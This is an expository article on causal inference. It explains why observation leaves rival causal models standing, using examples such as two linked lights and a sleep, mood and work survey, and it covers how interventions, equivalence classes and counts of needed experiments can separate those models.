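# Spurious alternative explanations in causal inference, and whether added interventions remove them

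## Causal models, interventions and rival explanations

Causal inference is the study of how to work out what causes what. It is used to predict the effects of actions such as changing a dose, disabling a gene or raising a tax. Several causal explanations often fit observations of an undisturbed system equally well, and the same is true of results from a handful of experiments. These explanations can still imply different results for an experiment that nobody has run. The usual remedy is to run more experiments, but how well this works depends on conditions that a very small example can show.

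### Two lights

Suppose two lights, X and Y, in a window across the street are always either both on or both off. X might cause Y, through a sensor that faces X and switches Y on and off. Y might cause X, through a sensor that faces Y and switches X. Or a hidden cause, such as a timer in the basement, might control both.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach started from a case much like this one in *The Direction of Time* (1956). In his example, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Common Cause Principle*, both lamps in a room go out suddenly, and people look for a burned-out fuse because two bulbs are unlikely to fail at the same moment by chance. His general principle, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), is that when two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or an earlier common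 cause produces both. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London are an awkward case for the principle, because both have risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, but there is no reason to think they share a cause. A shared trend is not much of a worry for lights that go on and off many times a day at irregular hours.

All three explanations predict exactly what we see, so watching the lights can't show which one is right. Suppose instead that someone goes into the room and forces one light into the opposite state.

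| Explanation | Someone switches X by hand | Someone switches Y by hand |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y follows | X stays as it was |
| Y causes X | Y stays as it was | X follows |
| A hidden cause drives both | Y stays as it was | X stays as it was |

If Y follows when X is switched, one experiment is enough to pick "X causes Y" from the three explanations, since Y would not have changed under "Y causes X" or the hidden timer. If Y does not change, only "X causes Y" is ruled out, and someone has to switch Y too. If X then follows, "Y causes X" remains, and if it does not, the timer remains. The table has no row for the case where each light follows the other. In that case, all three explanations are wrong and the true one was never on the list. For example, there might be two sensors, each connected to one light and facing the other.

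Kushnir, Gopnik and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Hidden Causal Structure*, tested a version of this on 54 undergraduates, using two boxes that glowed and played a tune. In one condition the boxes came on together several times, but when the experimenter pressed either box, the other stayed dark. Asked to draw the causes, 48% of students drew a hidden common cause and 13% drew one box causing the other. In a control condition the boxes glowed in the same pattern, but the experimenter only pointed at a box as it came on by itself, and 24% drew a common cause. The gap was wider in an earlier study with moving sticks, where students chose among four pictures. Kushnir, Gopnik and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring Hidden Causes*, found that 67% chose the common cause after interventions and 17% after pointing. Students who didn't choose a common cause had some justification, because the experimenters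 had shown them beforehand that causes in this setup sometimes fail. If a real cause works three times in four, the chance of two failures in a row is one in sixteen.

### Models, graphs and interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and possibly chance. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, and the rule is its *mechanism*. A *causal graph* is a diagram of the model, with an arrow from each parent to its effect and, unless stated otherwise, no loops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "direct" is relative to the variables in the model. If the sensor is added to the model, it replaces X as a parent of Y.

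Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and let U be a chance event that equals 1 with probability p. The three explanations of the lights become three causal models:

- X causes Y: X = U, and Y = X.
- Y causes X: Y = U, and X = Y.
- Hidden cause: H = U, X = H, and Y = H.

In all three, both lights are on with probability p and both are off otherwise. They are *observationally equivalent*, which means we cannot distinguish them using any amount of passively collected data.

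An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism as it was. Formally, this means replacing the variable's equation with a new one. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill on which the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match replaces the equation for the flame. The meat will cook differently, since its equation still holds and depends on the flame, but the gas level will not change.

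For the lights, the intervention replaces the equation for X with X = 1. If X causes Y, Y is now certain to be on. In the other two models, Y is on with probability p, as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability that Y is on when someone *turns* X on as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). This distinguishes it from P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability that Y is on when someone *sees* X on, which is 1 in all three models.

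Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, give a stricter definition, in which an intervention is an extra variable with two states and no causes of its own that acts directly only on its target. While it is off, the system runs as usual. When it is on, it alone fixes the probabilities of the target's values, and every other variable still depends on its direct causes as before. This is a *hard* intervention. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the biological example of gene knockouts, which fully suppress a gene's expression. A *soft* intervention changes how the target responds to its direct causes without removing their influence. Assigning people an income at random would be hard. Adding $10,000 a year to what they already earn is soft, because their income still depends on their education and their parents.

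The clause "and on nothing else" rules out interventions that affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a drug that does nothing, given to patients who recover because taking a pill raises their hopes. The experimenter controlled who took the drug, and recovery increased, but giving the pill also acted on the patients' hopes. The person who reaches for light X and brushes against the switch for Y has likewise acted on something besides the intended target.

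### From graphs to probabilities

When a causal model includes chance, researchers usually rely on two assumptions to connect its graph to data. The first, the *Markov condition*, is that, given the values of a variable's parents, no other variable carries further information about it, apart from its own direct and indirect effects. In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a theatre company often eat together, and the restaurant serves them tainted food on one night in ten. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights with tainted food, however, the illnesses are independent, since both actors are ill with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8. The food is the only parent of either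 illness, so once we know whether it was tainted, learning whether the leading man is ill tells us nothing more about the leading lady. If the graph omits the food, the condition fails, which is one reason hidden common causes are a problem.

*Faithfulness* runs the other way. It is the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph makes them so, never because effects happen to cancel. Suppose that exercise (X) lowers weight (Z) directly and also raises it by making people eat more (Y):

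Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

Here U and V are independent chance terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + cU + V. If b equals −ac, exercise drops out, and exercise and weight will be unrelated in the data even though two causal paths connect them. In linear models, the coefficients that cancel exactly make up a mathematically zero share of all possible coefficients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless calls faithfulness a methodological principle, a preference for graphs that imply an independence over graphs that merely permit it. That seems right, since some systems are designed to cancel effects, such as a good thermostat, which keeps the indoor temperature unrelated to the weather.

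### What makes an alternative spurious

A *spurious alternative* is a causal model that fits all the evidence so far, both passive observations and the outcomes of past interventions, but predicts the wrong outcome for at least one intervention. The candidate models that fit the evidence form the *surviving set*. A *separating intervention* for two models in this set is one for which they predict different outcomes. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses nearly the same notion, that of models that share a history but predict different outcomes under intervention. It also cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that for almost all causal models, observation alone leaves the effects of interventions undetermined, so someone who has only observed a system should expect rival models to fit the evidence.

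Some interventions cannot rule out a given rival explanation. In the example of exercise, food and weight, suppose the equations above are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to construct a rival model algebraically. Keep the equation for food, and replace the one for weight with Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. In this model food no longer causes weight, and an unmeasured factor, U, influences both. The two models predict the same correlations. They also predict the same results for every experiment that assigns exercise, since both give Z = (b + ac)X + cU + V whatever value the experimenter picks for X. Only an experiment that controls what people eat can distinguish them, however often the exercise experiment is repeated. The two models are therefore *interventionally equivalent* with respect to interventions on exercise. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*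 (2020) gives a similar pair of models, which can be distinguished by intervening on either of two variables but not by intervening on a third.

A spurious alternative is easy to confuse with a spurious correlation, but it is a model rather than a fact about the data. A correlation between two things is spurious when neither causes the other, as with a falling barometer and the storm that follows. If the timer drives both lights, their correlation is spurious and "X causes Y" is a spurious alternative. If X does cause Y, the correlation is not spurious, and the timer explanation is the spurious alternative.

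Models that are written differently are not always rivals. The equation for the grill's gas level could include an extra term, zero times how well the meat is cooked, and still describe the same mechanism. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), a test in which language models infer mechanisms from interventions, scores a proposed mechanism on what it does, not on how its formula is written. When the task is to find a rival model, the answer must include an intervention that distinguishes it from the original. By this standard, even models that differ in substance may count as the same. Suppose the recovery rate in a drug trial is 50% both with and without the drug. One model could have the drug affecting nobody, while another has it curing the half who would have stayed ill and preventing the other half from recovering. The two models differ on what would have happened to a particular patient, but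 they give the same probabilities under every intervention. More generally, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that, without hidden common causes, two models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities agree about all interventions. Such models are not spurious alternatives to each other, though the difference between them may matter to a patient.

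Estimation error is a different problem. Someone who watches the lights for an hour may conclude that they are on 60% of the time when the true figure is 50%. A month of watching will correct that error, but it won't help them choose between the sensor and the timer, because both models predict the same observations.

### The argument for adding interventions

Here, a candidate model is false if it disagrees with the truth about some intervention, and an intervention is feasible if somebody could carry it out. If five conditions hold, added interventions leave only models that agree with the truth about every feasible intervention.

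1. The truth is among the candidates. Someone choosing between the sensor and the timer will never arrive at two sensors facing each other, however many switches they flip.
2. Every false candidate disagrees with the truth about some feasible intervention. If nobody can control what people eat, the rival account of exercise and weight is safe from every experiment that anyone can do.
3. Somebody actually runs such interventions. Each false candidate has to face at least one that separates it from the truth, and a large number of experiments does not guarantee this.
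4. Each intervention did what the experimenter took it to do, and the experimenter measured its outcome well enough. A hand that brushes the wrong switch violates the first half, and two presses of a button that works three times in four may violate the second.
5. The reasoner drops what the evidence refutes and finds a model that survives. This is a condition on the person or program doing the inference, who may cling to a refuted model or fail to find a good one among very many.

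Every false candidate is wrong about some feasible intervention (condition 2). Somebody has run that intervention (condition 3), and the record of its outcome is sound (condition 4). The record therefore contradicts the candidate, and the reasoner has dropped it (condition 5). The true model was among the candidates from the start (condition 1), and no sound record contradicts it, so at least one candidate always survives.

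## Why observation leaves several causal structures standing

Watching the two lights could not rule out any of the three explanations. With more variables, observation can rule out some causal graphs, because graphs can differ in which variables they make independent. Several graphs usually remain possible, and when there are no hidden common causes, an exact rule determines which ones.

### Three graphs with the same correlations

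Suppose a survey measures how well people sleep (X), their mood (Y) and how much work they get done (Z). Good sleep might improve mood, which in turn helps people work: X → Y → Z. The arrows might run the other way, X ← Y ← Z, if a productive day lifts people's mood and a good mood helps them sleep. Or mood might affect both of the others, X ← Y → Z. Assume that all effects are linear, that the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and that the units give every variable a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a coefficient of 0.8 between sleep and mood and 0.5 between mood and work, the three models are:

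- X → Y → Z: Y = 0.8X + U, and Z = 0.5Y + V.
- X ← Y ← Z: Y = 0.5Z + V, and X = 0.8Y + U.
- X ← Y → Z: X = 0.8Y + U, and Z = 0.5Y + V.

U and V are independent noise terms with variances 0.36 and 0.75, so every variable has variance 1. The variable with no parents consists only of noise.

In the first model, substituting the equation for Y into the one for Z gives Z = 0.4X + 0.5U + V, so sleep and work have a correlation of 0.4. The same substitution in the second model gives X = 0.4Z + 0.8V + U, and the correlation is again 0.4. In the third, sleep and work are related only through mood, and their correlation is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. All three models therefore imply correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Means, variances and correlations completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so we could not tell the models apart even with a survey of a billion people. But if somebody improves everyone's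 sleep by one unit, work rises by 0.4 on average in the first model and not at all in the other two.

In a fourth graph, X → Y ← Z, sleep and work each affect mood. With the same coefficients, Y = 0.8X + 0.5Z + W, where W is noise with variance 0.11.

| Graph | X and Y | Y and Z | X and Z | X and Z, among people with the same Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
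| X ← Y → Z | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.77 |

In the first three graphs, sleep and work are correlated, but the correlation disappears among people in the same mood. In the fourth, sleep and work are unrelated in the population but strongly related among people in the same mood. For example, if someone slept badly but is cheerful, a productive day is a likely reason. No choice of coefficients in the fourth graph can produce a correlation between sleep and work in the population, so finding one in a survey rules that graph out.

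### When two graphs are equivalent

Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if, whatever mechanisms we give to one, we can choose mechanisms for the other that produce the same probabilities. The two resulting causal models are then observationally equivalent. This does not depend on Gaussian noise. Verma and Pearl point out in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990), for a three-variable example like this one, that Bayes' rule lets us write the joint probability of X and Y either as P(X)P(Y | X) or as P(Y)P(X | Y). We can therefore calculate the probabilities for one direction from those for the other.

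Verma and Pearl also give a way to test equivalence without using probabilities: two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are *adjacent* if an arrow joins them, in either direction. A *collider* is a variable that two arrows point to, like Y in X → Y ← Z, and it is *unshielded* if the two variables those arrows come from are not adjacent.

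We can detect both features in the data. Assuming faithfulness, adjacent variables stay dependent whatever other variables we hold fixed, whereas two non-adjacent variables become independent when we hold all their parents fixed. At an unshielded collider, holding the middle variable fixed creates a dependence between the outer variables, X and Z, while at any other unshielded meeting point it helps to remove one. If an arrow also joins X and Z, nothing we hold fixed will make them independent, so we lose this contrast. Shielded colliders therefore don't count as a distinguishing feature, and all six loop-free graphs with an arrow between every pair of three variables are equivalent.

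Without the faithfulness assumption, even the fully connected graphs can fit the sleep data. In one such graph, sleep affects work directly, with a coefficient of 0.4, and both affect mood, with Y = 0.714X + 0.214Z plus noise. The correlations are again 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 to within rounding. Sleep and work are again independent among people in the same mood, but here it is because the direct effect of sleep on work cancels the dependence created by conditioning on mood. Someone who assumes faithfulness rejects this graph, and will be wrong if it is the true one.

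Researchers summarise a class of equivalent graphs in one partly directed graph. It has an arrow where an edge points the same way in every member of the class and a plain line where the direction varies. Verma and Pearl call it the completed pattern, while Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, use the now more common names *essential graph* and CPDAG. For the first three sleep graphs, it is X — Y — Z, with no arrows. For X → Y ← Z, it is that graph itself, since the class has no other member.

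To build the class graph from data, Verma and Pearl first look for a set of other variables that makes each pair of variables independent. If no such set exists, they draw a line between the pair. They then find the unshielded colliders and add their arrowheads. Finally, if pointing a remaining line one way would create a new unshielded collider or a loop, they point it the other way. Suppose the survey also records how often people smile (S), that sleep and work both affect mood, and that mood affects smiling. The line between mood and smiling isn't part of a collider. But if smiling caused mood, its arrow would meet the arrow from sleep at mood and form a new unshielded collider, which the data would have shown. So the arrow must run from mood to smiling. Observation alone therefore fixes every direction in this graph, provided that faithfulness holds and nothing is hidden. Even then, the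 class graph gives only the arrows, which may not determine the mechanisms.

### How many graphs share a class

With three variables there are 25 possible graphs without loops, and they fall into 11 classes.

| Lines between the three variables | Classes | Graphs in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two, meeting at a collider | 3 | 1 |
| Two, not meeting at a collider | 3 | 3 |
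| Three | 1 | 6 |

Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, used a computer to sort every graph on up to ten variables into equivalence classes. For ten variables there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, averaging 3.7 graphs each. Just over a quarter of the classes have a single member, and 99% have 24 or fewer. The largest class contains the graphs in which every pair of variables is adjacent, and has 10! members, or about 3.6 million.

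These figures make observation look more decisive than it is because they count each class once, whereas a graph picked at random is more likely to come from a large class. With three variables, the average class has 2.3 members, but such a graph belongs to a class with 3.2 members on average. With ten, a quarter of the classes have one member, but these contain only about 7% of the graphs. The average class size for a random graph still stays small. Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* that it never exceeds a fixed constant, however many variables there are.

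That result holds when every graph is equally likely, and most possible graphs are dense, with arrows between a large share of the pairs of variables. Dense graphs have many colliders, which fix the directions of arrows. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, expect useful real-world graphs to be sparse. They prove that if the average number of arrows at each variable stays bounded as the graph grows, the expected class size instead grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

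The proof uses the fact that reversing an arrow from A to B gives an equivalent graph exactly when A and B have the same parents, not counting A itself. This condition holds when A has no parents and B has no parent other than A. Sparse graphs contain many such pairs, and if the pairs share no variables, each arrow can be reversed independently of the others. Twenty such pairs give at least 2²⁰ equivalent graphs, or about a million.

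The proof is about very large graphs. For the sparsest graphs it covers, its constants don't guarantee even one reversible pair until there are more than two million variables, and Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of smaller graphs. *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs* (2012) used sampling and reports that most sparse class graphs have few undirected lines, in small clusters. This is again a count of classes rather than graphs, and a class with only small clusters can still contain many graphs, because the numbers of possible orientations for each cluster multiply. A class with ten separate undirected lines, for example, contains 1,024 graphs.

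Allowing hidden common causes makes the problem worse. Jahn and colleagues show that the expected class size then grows at least exponentially in the square of the number of variables, even when every graph is equally likely. Graphs in the same class may also differ in which variables are adjacent. For example, if X causes Y, Y causes Z, and a hidden factor influences both Y and Z, we cannot tell from patterns of independence whether X also affects Z directly. Graphs with loops also have exponentially large classes, partly because a loop can be reversed if the arrows coming into it are moved along by one place.

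### The causal hierarchy theorem

All these counts are limited to graphs of a certain kind, which are compared only by the independences they imply. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, ask what we can infer from observation if the candidates are all the loop-free causal models of the measured variables, with any hidden causes allowed. They sort causal questions into three layers. The first is about what we see, such as how often people who take aspirin have headaches. The second is about what would happen if we intervened, for example by giving everyone aspirin. The third is about what would have happened to particular people had they acted differently.

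Their *causal hierarchy theorem* is that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer every question in the next. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to intervening has no exceptions, since for every causal model there is another model that gives the same observational probabilities but different results for some intervention.

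When the variables depend on each other, a rival explanation is easy to build. In the sleep survey, a single hidden cause could set all three variables, just as the timer in the basement controlled both lights. The hidden cause picks a complete row of the survey (a sleep score, a mood score and a work score) with the same probabilities as in the real population, and each variable copies its own entry from that row. This explanation reproduces the correlations and everything else a survey could measure, but under it, improving someone's sleep does nothing to their mood or their work.

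If no variable depends on any other, the rival model has to contain an effect that observation doesn't show. Suppose that X is a fair coin and Y is always 0. In the rival model, a hidden coin sets X, and Y is 1 only when X differs from the hidden coin. Without intervention, X always matches the hidden coin, so Y is always 0 and the two models produce the same observations. But if someone forces X to be 1, Y becomes 1 half the time in the rival model.

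Researchers can sometimes learn causes from observation. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, and much of their chapter explains how to predict the effects of interventions from observations when the causal graph is known but the mechanisms are not. The theorem rules out doing so with no causal assumptions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) adds that the assumptions aren't enough by themselves either. An arrow from sleep to mood doesn't specify how large the effect is, so someone still has to collect the data.

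Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, argue that assumptions strong enough to license causal conclusions cannot be verified statistically, even in principle. Their main theorem is about the step from experiments to what would have happened to particular people, and it holds even if we know the time order of all the variables. The argument is shorter for the step from observation to experiment. A survey cannot confirm that there is no hidden common cause, because the row-copying rival fits the survey perfectly.

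### Choosing a graph by the shape of the noise

The sleep models are indistinguishable partly because their noise is Gaussian. In *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) show that observation can pick out a single graph if the noise terms are non-Gaussian and independent, all effects are linear, the graph has no loops, and there are no hidden common causes. Their method doesn't assume faithfulness, so it can in principle find the effect of exercise on weight even when two paths cancel exactly.

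Their method is for continuous variables, but two coin tosses are enough to show the idea. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let U be another such toss, and let Y = X + U, so Y is −2, 0 or 2. A linear model with the arrow reversed would have to express X as a multiple of Y plus independent noise. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves an error of X − Y/2. When Y is 2 or −2, X must equal Y/2, so the error is zero. When Y is 0, the error is 1 or −1. The error is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y, so it isn't independent noise and the reversed model doesn't fit. If X and U were Gaussian with equal variance, the error would be independent of Y and the reversed model would fit.

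With many variables, Shimizu and colleagues write the model as x = Bx + e, where x lists the variables, B contains the coefficients and e lists the noise terms. Solving for x gives x = (I − B)⁻¹e, so every variable is a mixture of independent noise terms. Independent component analysis can separate these terms when the noise is non-Gaussian, but it doesn't identify which term belongs to which variable. Because the model has no loops, only one matching is possible. The coefficients in B then show which arrows exist and where they point.

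If some of the noise is Gaussian, the data may identify only part of the graph. *Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (Hoyer, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a chain from x to y to z in which only the noise in z is non-Gaussian. The data then determine the direction of the arrow between y and z but not of the one between x and y, so two of the three equivalent graphs remain possible. Non-Gaussian noise in a variable determines the direction of every arrow that touches it, so if the noise in y had been the non-Gaussian one, both directions would have been determined. The whole graph is always identified if at most one noise term is Gaussian. If all of them are Gaussian, the standard method returns nonsense and does not even find the right equivalence class.

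Hoyer and colleagues therefore find the class first, by testing for independence, and then use the shape of the noise to choose within it. They tried this on 20 simulated systems of six variables. When they supplied the true class, the program got all 101 identifiable arrows right. When it estimated the class with a standard algorithm, it got 72 right and reversed 14. The assumptions about noise were true in both cases, so the errors came from mistakes in testing for independence on finite samples.

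A larger sample won't correct an error caused by a false assumption. Shimizu and colleagues say they can't guarantee their method's results when its assumptions fail. They offer statistical tests that catch some violations, but they accept that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions and that controlled experiments are the only way to verify a causal model. For example, suppose a hidden coin toss H sets X exactly, and Y = H + U. The data are the same as when Y = X + U, so the method will wrongly indicate that X causes Y, and no test of fit will reveal the mistake. An experiment that sets X directly will reveal it, because Y won't change. If X had some non-Gaussian noise of its own, a researcher with a large enough sample would find that neither direction fits, and so would know that something was wrong.

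Assumptions of this sort can substitute for an experiment because they rule out candidate causal structures before any data are collected. If such an assumption is false, it also rules out the true structure, and condition 1 of the five conditions fails.

### Finding causes without intervening

Philosophers separately dispute whether science needs intervention at all. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, argues that intervention is not necessary for finding causes and does not always give better evidence. Her main example of finding a cause without intervention is John Snow's work on cholera in nineteenth-century London. Snow mapped the affected households and found that infections followed the water supply. He traced one outbreak to a shared well and another to a company whose water was contaminated upstream. A household's water supply did not depend on factors such as social class,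 so Londoners were in effect already divided into a treatment group and a control group. Mikhalevich says the results would have been no different if Snow had sent tainted water to randomly chosen homes.

This seems right, but it doesn't conflict with the hierarchy theorem. Mikhalevich uses "intervention" for a deliberate act by an investigator, which causal models don't require. If something outside the system fixed each household's water supply regardless of everything else that affects cholera, that was an intervention in the formal sense. Snow's inference depends on this condition. If the dirtier water had gone mainly to poorer and more crowded streets, crowding would have remained a rival explanation, and the map alone could not have ruled it out.

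Mikhalevich's argument about the quality of evidence is a reply to the philosopher Samir Okasha, who considers how to test a generalisation of the form "everything that is F is G". Okasha argues that an experimenter who makes something F and then checks whether it is G risks finding a counterexample, whereas an observer merely comes across things that are both. Mikhalevich answers that the order in which researchers learn the two facts is what matters. If they already know that an animal is socially intelligent and then test whether it can reason about causes, they put the generalisation at just as much risk as if they had made the animal socially intelligent themselves.

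That answer works for many generalisations, but it fails when F has causes that also affect G. For example, an observer testing "whenever a barometer falls, a storm follows" can find a thousand falling barometers, wait each time, and see a storm each time. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand will get a falling barometer and no storm. Whether a storm follows depends on what made the barometer fall, so knowing about the fall in advance is no substitute for causing it.

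In her best cases, background knowledge has already ruled out most rival explanations. In 2015 the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves from two colliding black holes, an event nobody could have arranged. Physicists didn't need an experiment to rule out that the detectors had caused the collision, and a local disturbance was unlikely to explain the signal because the two detectors were 3,000 kilometres apart.

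Mikhalevich concludes that the advantages of intervention are either practical, such as not having to wait for events to happen by themselves, or not unique to intervention. One of her examples of a practical advantage is a study by the ethologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who watched a troop of baboons in Botswana for years and became convinced that the animals kept track of each other's rank. They then played recordings in which a high-ranking baboon seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one, partly to rule out the possibility that the baboons were only reacting to learned associations. The recordings saved time, but they also left out the fights and other visible signs that might have come with a real change of rank, which the baboons could have been responding to instead.

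## How interventions separate causal structures, and how many are needed

Three graphs remain possible after the sleep survey: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z, where X is sleep, Y is mood and Z is work. They imply the same correlations but differ in what happens when somebody sets one of the variables, and a single experiment can be enough to choose between them. Larger systems usually need more experiments. We assume throughout that there are no hidden common causes, that faithfulness holds unless stated otherwise, and that every intervention is hard and acts only on its targets.

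### Setting one variable in the sleep survey

Suppose a researcher sets everyone's mood to 2, two standard deviations above average. If X → Y → Z is true, mood no longer depends on sleep, so sleep stays at its average of 0, and work rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1. If X ← Y ← Z is true, sleep rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and work stays at 0. If X ← Y → Z is true, sleep rises to 1.6 and work rises to 1. The table also gives the averages for experiments that set sleep or work to 2.

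| Graph | Set sleep to 2 | Set mood to 2 | Set work to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | mood 1.6, work 0.8 | sleep 0, work 1 | sleep 0, mood 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | mood 0, work 0 | sleep 1.6, work 0 | sleep 0.8, mood 1 |
| X ← Y → Z | mood 0, work 0 | sleep 1.6, work 1 | sleep 0, mood 0 |

Each graph implies a different result for the mood experiment, so that experiment leaves only one of them. Setting sleep may leave two. If mood and work rise, only X → Y → Z remains, but if they stay at 0, both of the other graphs remain. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many people or setting sleep to 3 won't separate those two, because they imply the same results for every experiment that sets only sleep.

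In general, an intervention removes a candidate only if the outcome contradicts the candidate's prediction. If all the remaining candidates predict the same outcome and one of them is true, that outcome will occur and none of them will be removed.

An outcome can also contradict every remaining graph, which means that the true model was not among the candidates. Suppose the researcher sets mood to 2 and neither sleep nor work changes. None of the three graphs predicts this. The fully connected graph does, but the faithfulness assumption ruled it out because its effects cancel. Setting sleep would not have exposed the mistake, because the fully connected graph predicts the same averages as X → Y → Z, 1.6 for mood and 0.8 for work.

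### When experiments cannot tell two graphs apart

Two graphs are *interventionally equivalent* for a set of experiments if, whatever mechanisms we give to one, we can choose mechanisms for the other that produce the same probabilities in every experiment. Passive observation counts as an experiment in which the researcher sets nothing. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that we can test for this using only the graphs:

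1. Compare the two graphs as they stand. If they differ in their adjacencies or their unshielded colliders, they are not equivalent.
2. For each experiment, erase from both graphs every arrow that points into a variable the researcher sets.
3. Compare the adjacencies that remain. The graphs are equivalent if these match in every experiment.

In the sleep survey, setting sleep (X) removes no arrows from X → Y → Z. In X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z, it removes the arrow from mood (Y) to sleep, leaving only the arrow between mood and work (Z). That arrow points in opposite directions in the two graphs, but the adjacencies match, so the graphs are equivalent for this experiment. Setting mood leaves only Y → Z in X → Y → Z, only X ← Y in X ← Y ← Z, and both arrows in X ← Y → Z, so no two of the three graphs are equivalent.

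The test works only if, for every variable, at least one experiment leaves that variable alone. Suppose the only data on two variables, A and B, come from an experiment that sets A. If B does not respond, then either B causes A or the two are unconnected. The researcher can't tell which, because setting A removed any influence B had on it. Observing the undisturbed system or running a second experiment that sets B would distinguish these cases. If each variable is left alone at least once, any two graphs that observation can distinguish remain distinguishable, so interventions can only split the observational classes into smaller ones.

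An experiment that sets exactly one of two adjacent variables therefore reveals the direction of the arrow between them. Step 2 erases the arrow if it points into the variable that was set and keeps it otherwise, so two graphs with opposite directions for that arrow will fail the comparison in step 3. An experiment that sets both variables erases the arrow whichever way it points.

### How one arrow settles others

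Once an experiment has revealed the directions of some arrows, we can often deduce the directions of others. The standard rules for this come from Meek's *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (2013), first published in 1995. They exclude any direction that would create a loop or a new unshielded collider, like the argument that fixed the arrow from mood to smiling. A plain line again marks an unknown direction.

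- If A → B and B — C, and A and C are not adjacent, then B → C. The opposite arrow would create a new unshielded collider at B.
- If A → B → C and A — C, then A → C. The opposite arrow would create a loop.
- If A — B, A — C and A — D, if C and D both point to B, and if C and D are not adjacent, then A → B. If B pointed to A, then C and D would have to point to A as well to avoid loops, and they would form a new unshielded collider there.
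- If A — B, A — C and A — D, if D → C → B, and if B and D are not adjacent, then A → B. If B pointed to A, then C and D would again have to point to A to avoid loops, and B and D would form a new unshielded collider.

Meek proves that applying the first three rules until nothing changes finds every direction that observation determines. Adding the fourth rule also finds every direction that follows when some are already known from another source, such as the order in which events happened.

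The six equivalent graphs in which all three variables are adjacent each correspond to one order of the variables. In this example, the true order is sleep, mood, work. Setting sleep shows that it affects both of the others but leaves the arrow between mood and work undetermined, so two orders remain possible. Setting work also leaves two, because it doesn't determine the arrow between sleep and mood. Setting mood shows that sleep affects mood and mood affects work. The second rule then implies that sleep affects work directly, so only one order remains. The researcher doesn't know which variable is in the middle, so the chance of finishing in one experiment is one in three.

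*Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) shows that, if we already have observational data, two sets of interventions together orient exactly the arrows that at least one of them would orient by itself. Combining an arrow from each set never triggers a rule that orients any others. The order of the experiments also makes no difference. Looking at the results before choosing the next experiment is useful only for choosing a better target.

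### How many experiments always suffice

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments guarantee that a researcher can identify any graph on N variables. They assume that each experiment has enough data to reveal every independence. For any pair of variables, an experiment can be one of three things:

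- a *directional test*, if it randomises exactly one of the two;
- an *adjacency test*, if it randomises neither;
- a *zero-information test*, if it randomises both.

As the example of A and B showed, one directional test may not be enough. In the worst case, every pair needs either a directional test and an adjacency test, or two directional tests, one randomising each member.

If the researcher can set only one variable per experiment, N − 1 experiments suffice for N variables when N is at least three. The researcher sets each variable except one, each in its own experiment. Every pair then includes at least one variable that the researcher sets, and the other experiments provide any second test the pair needs.

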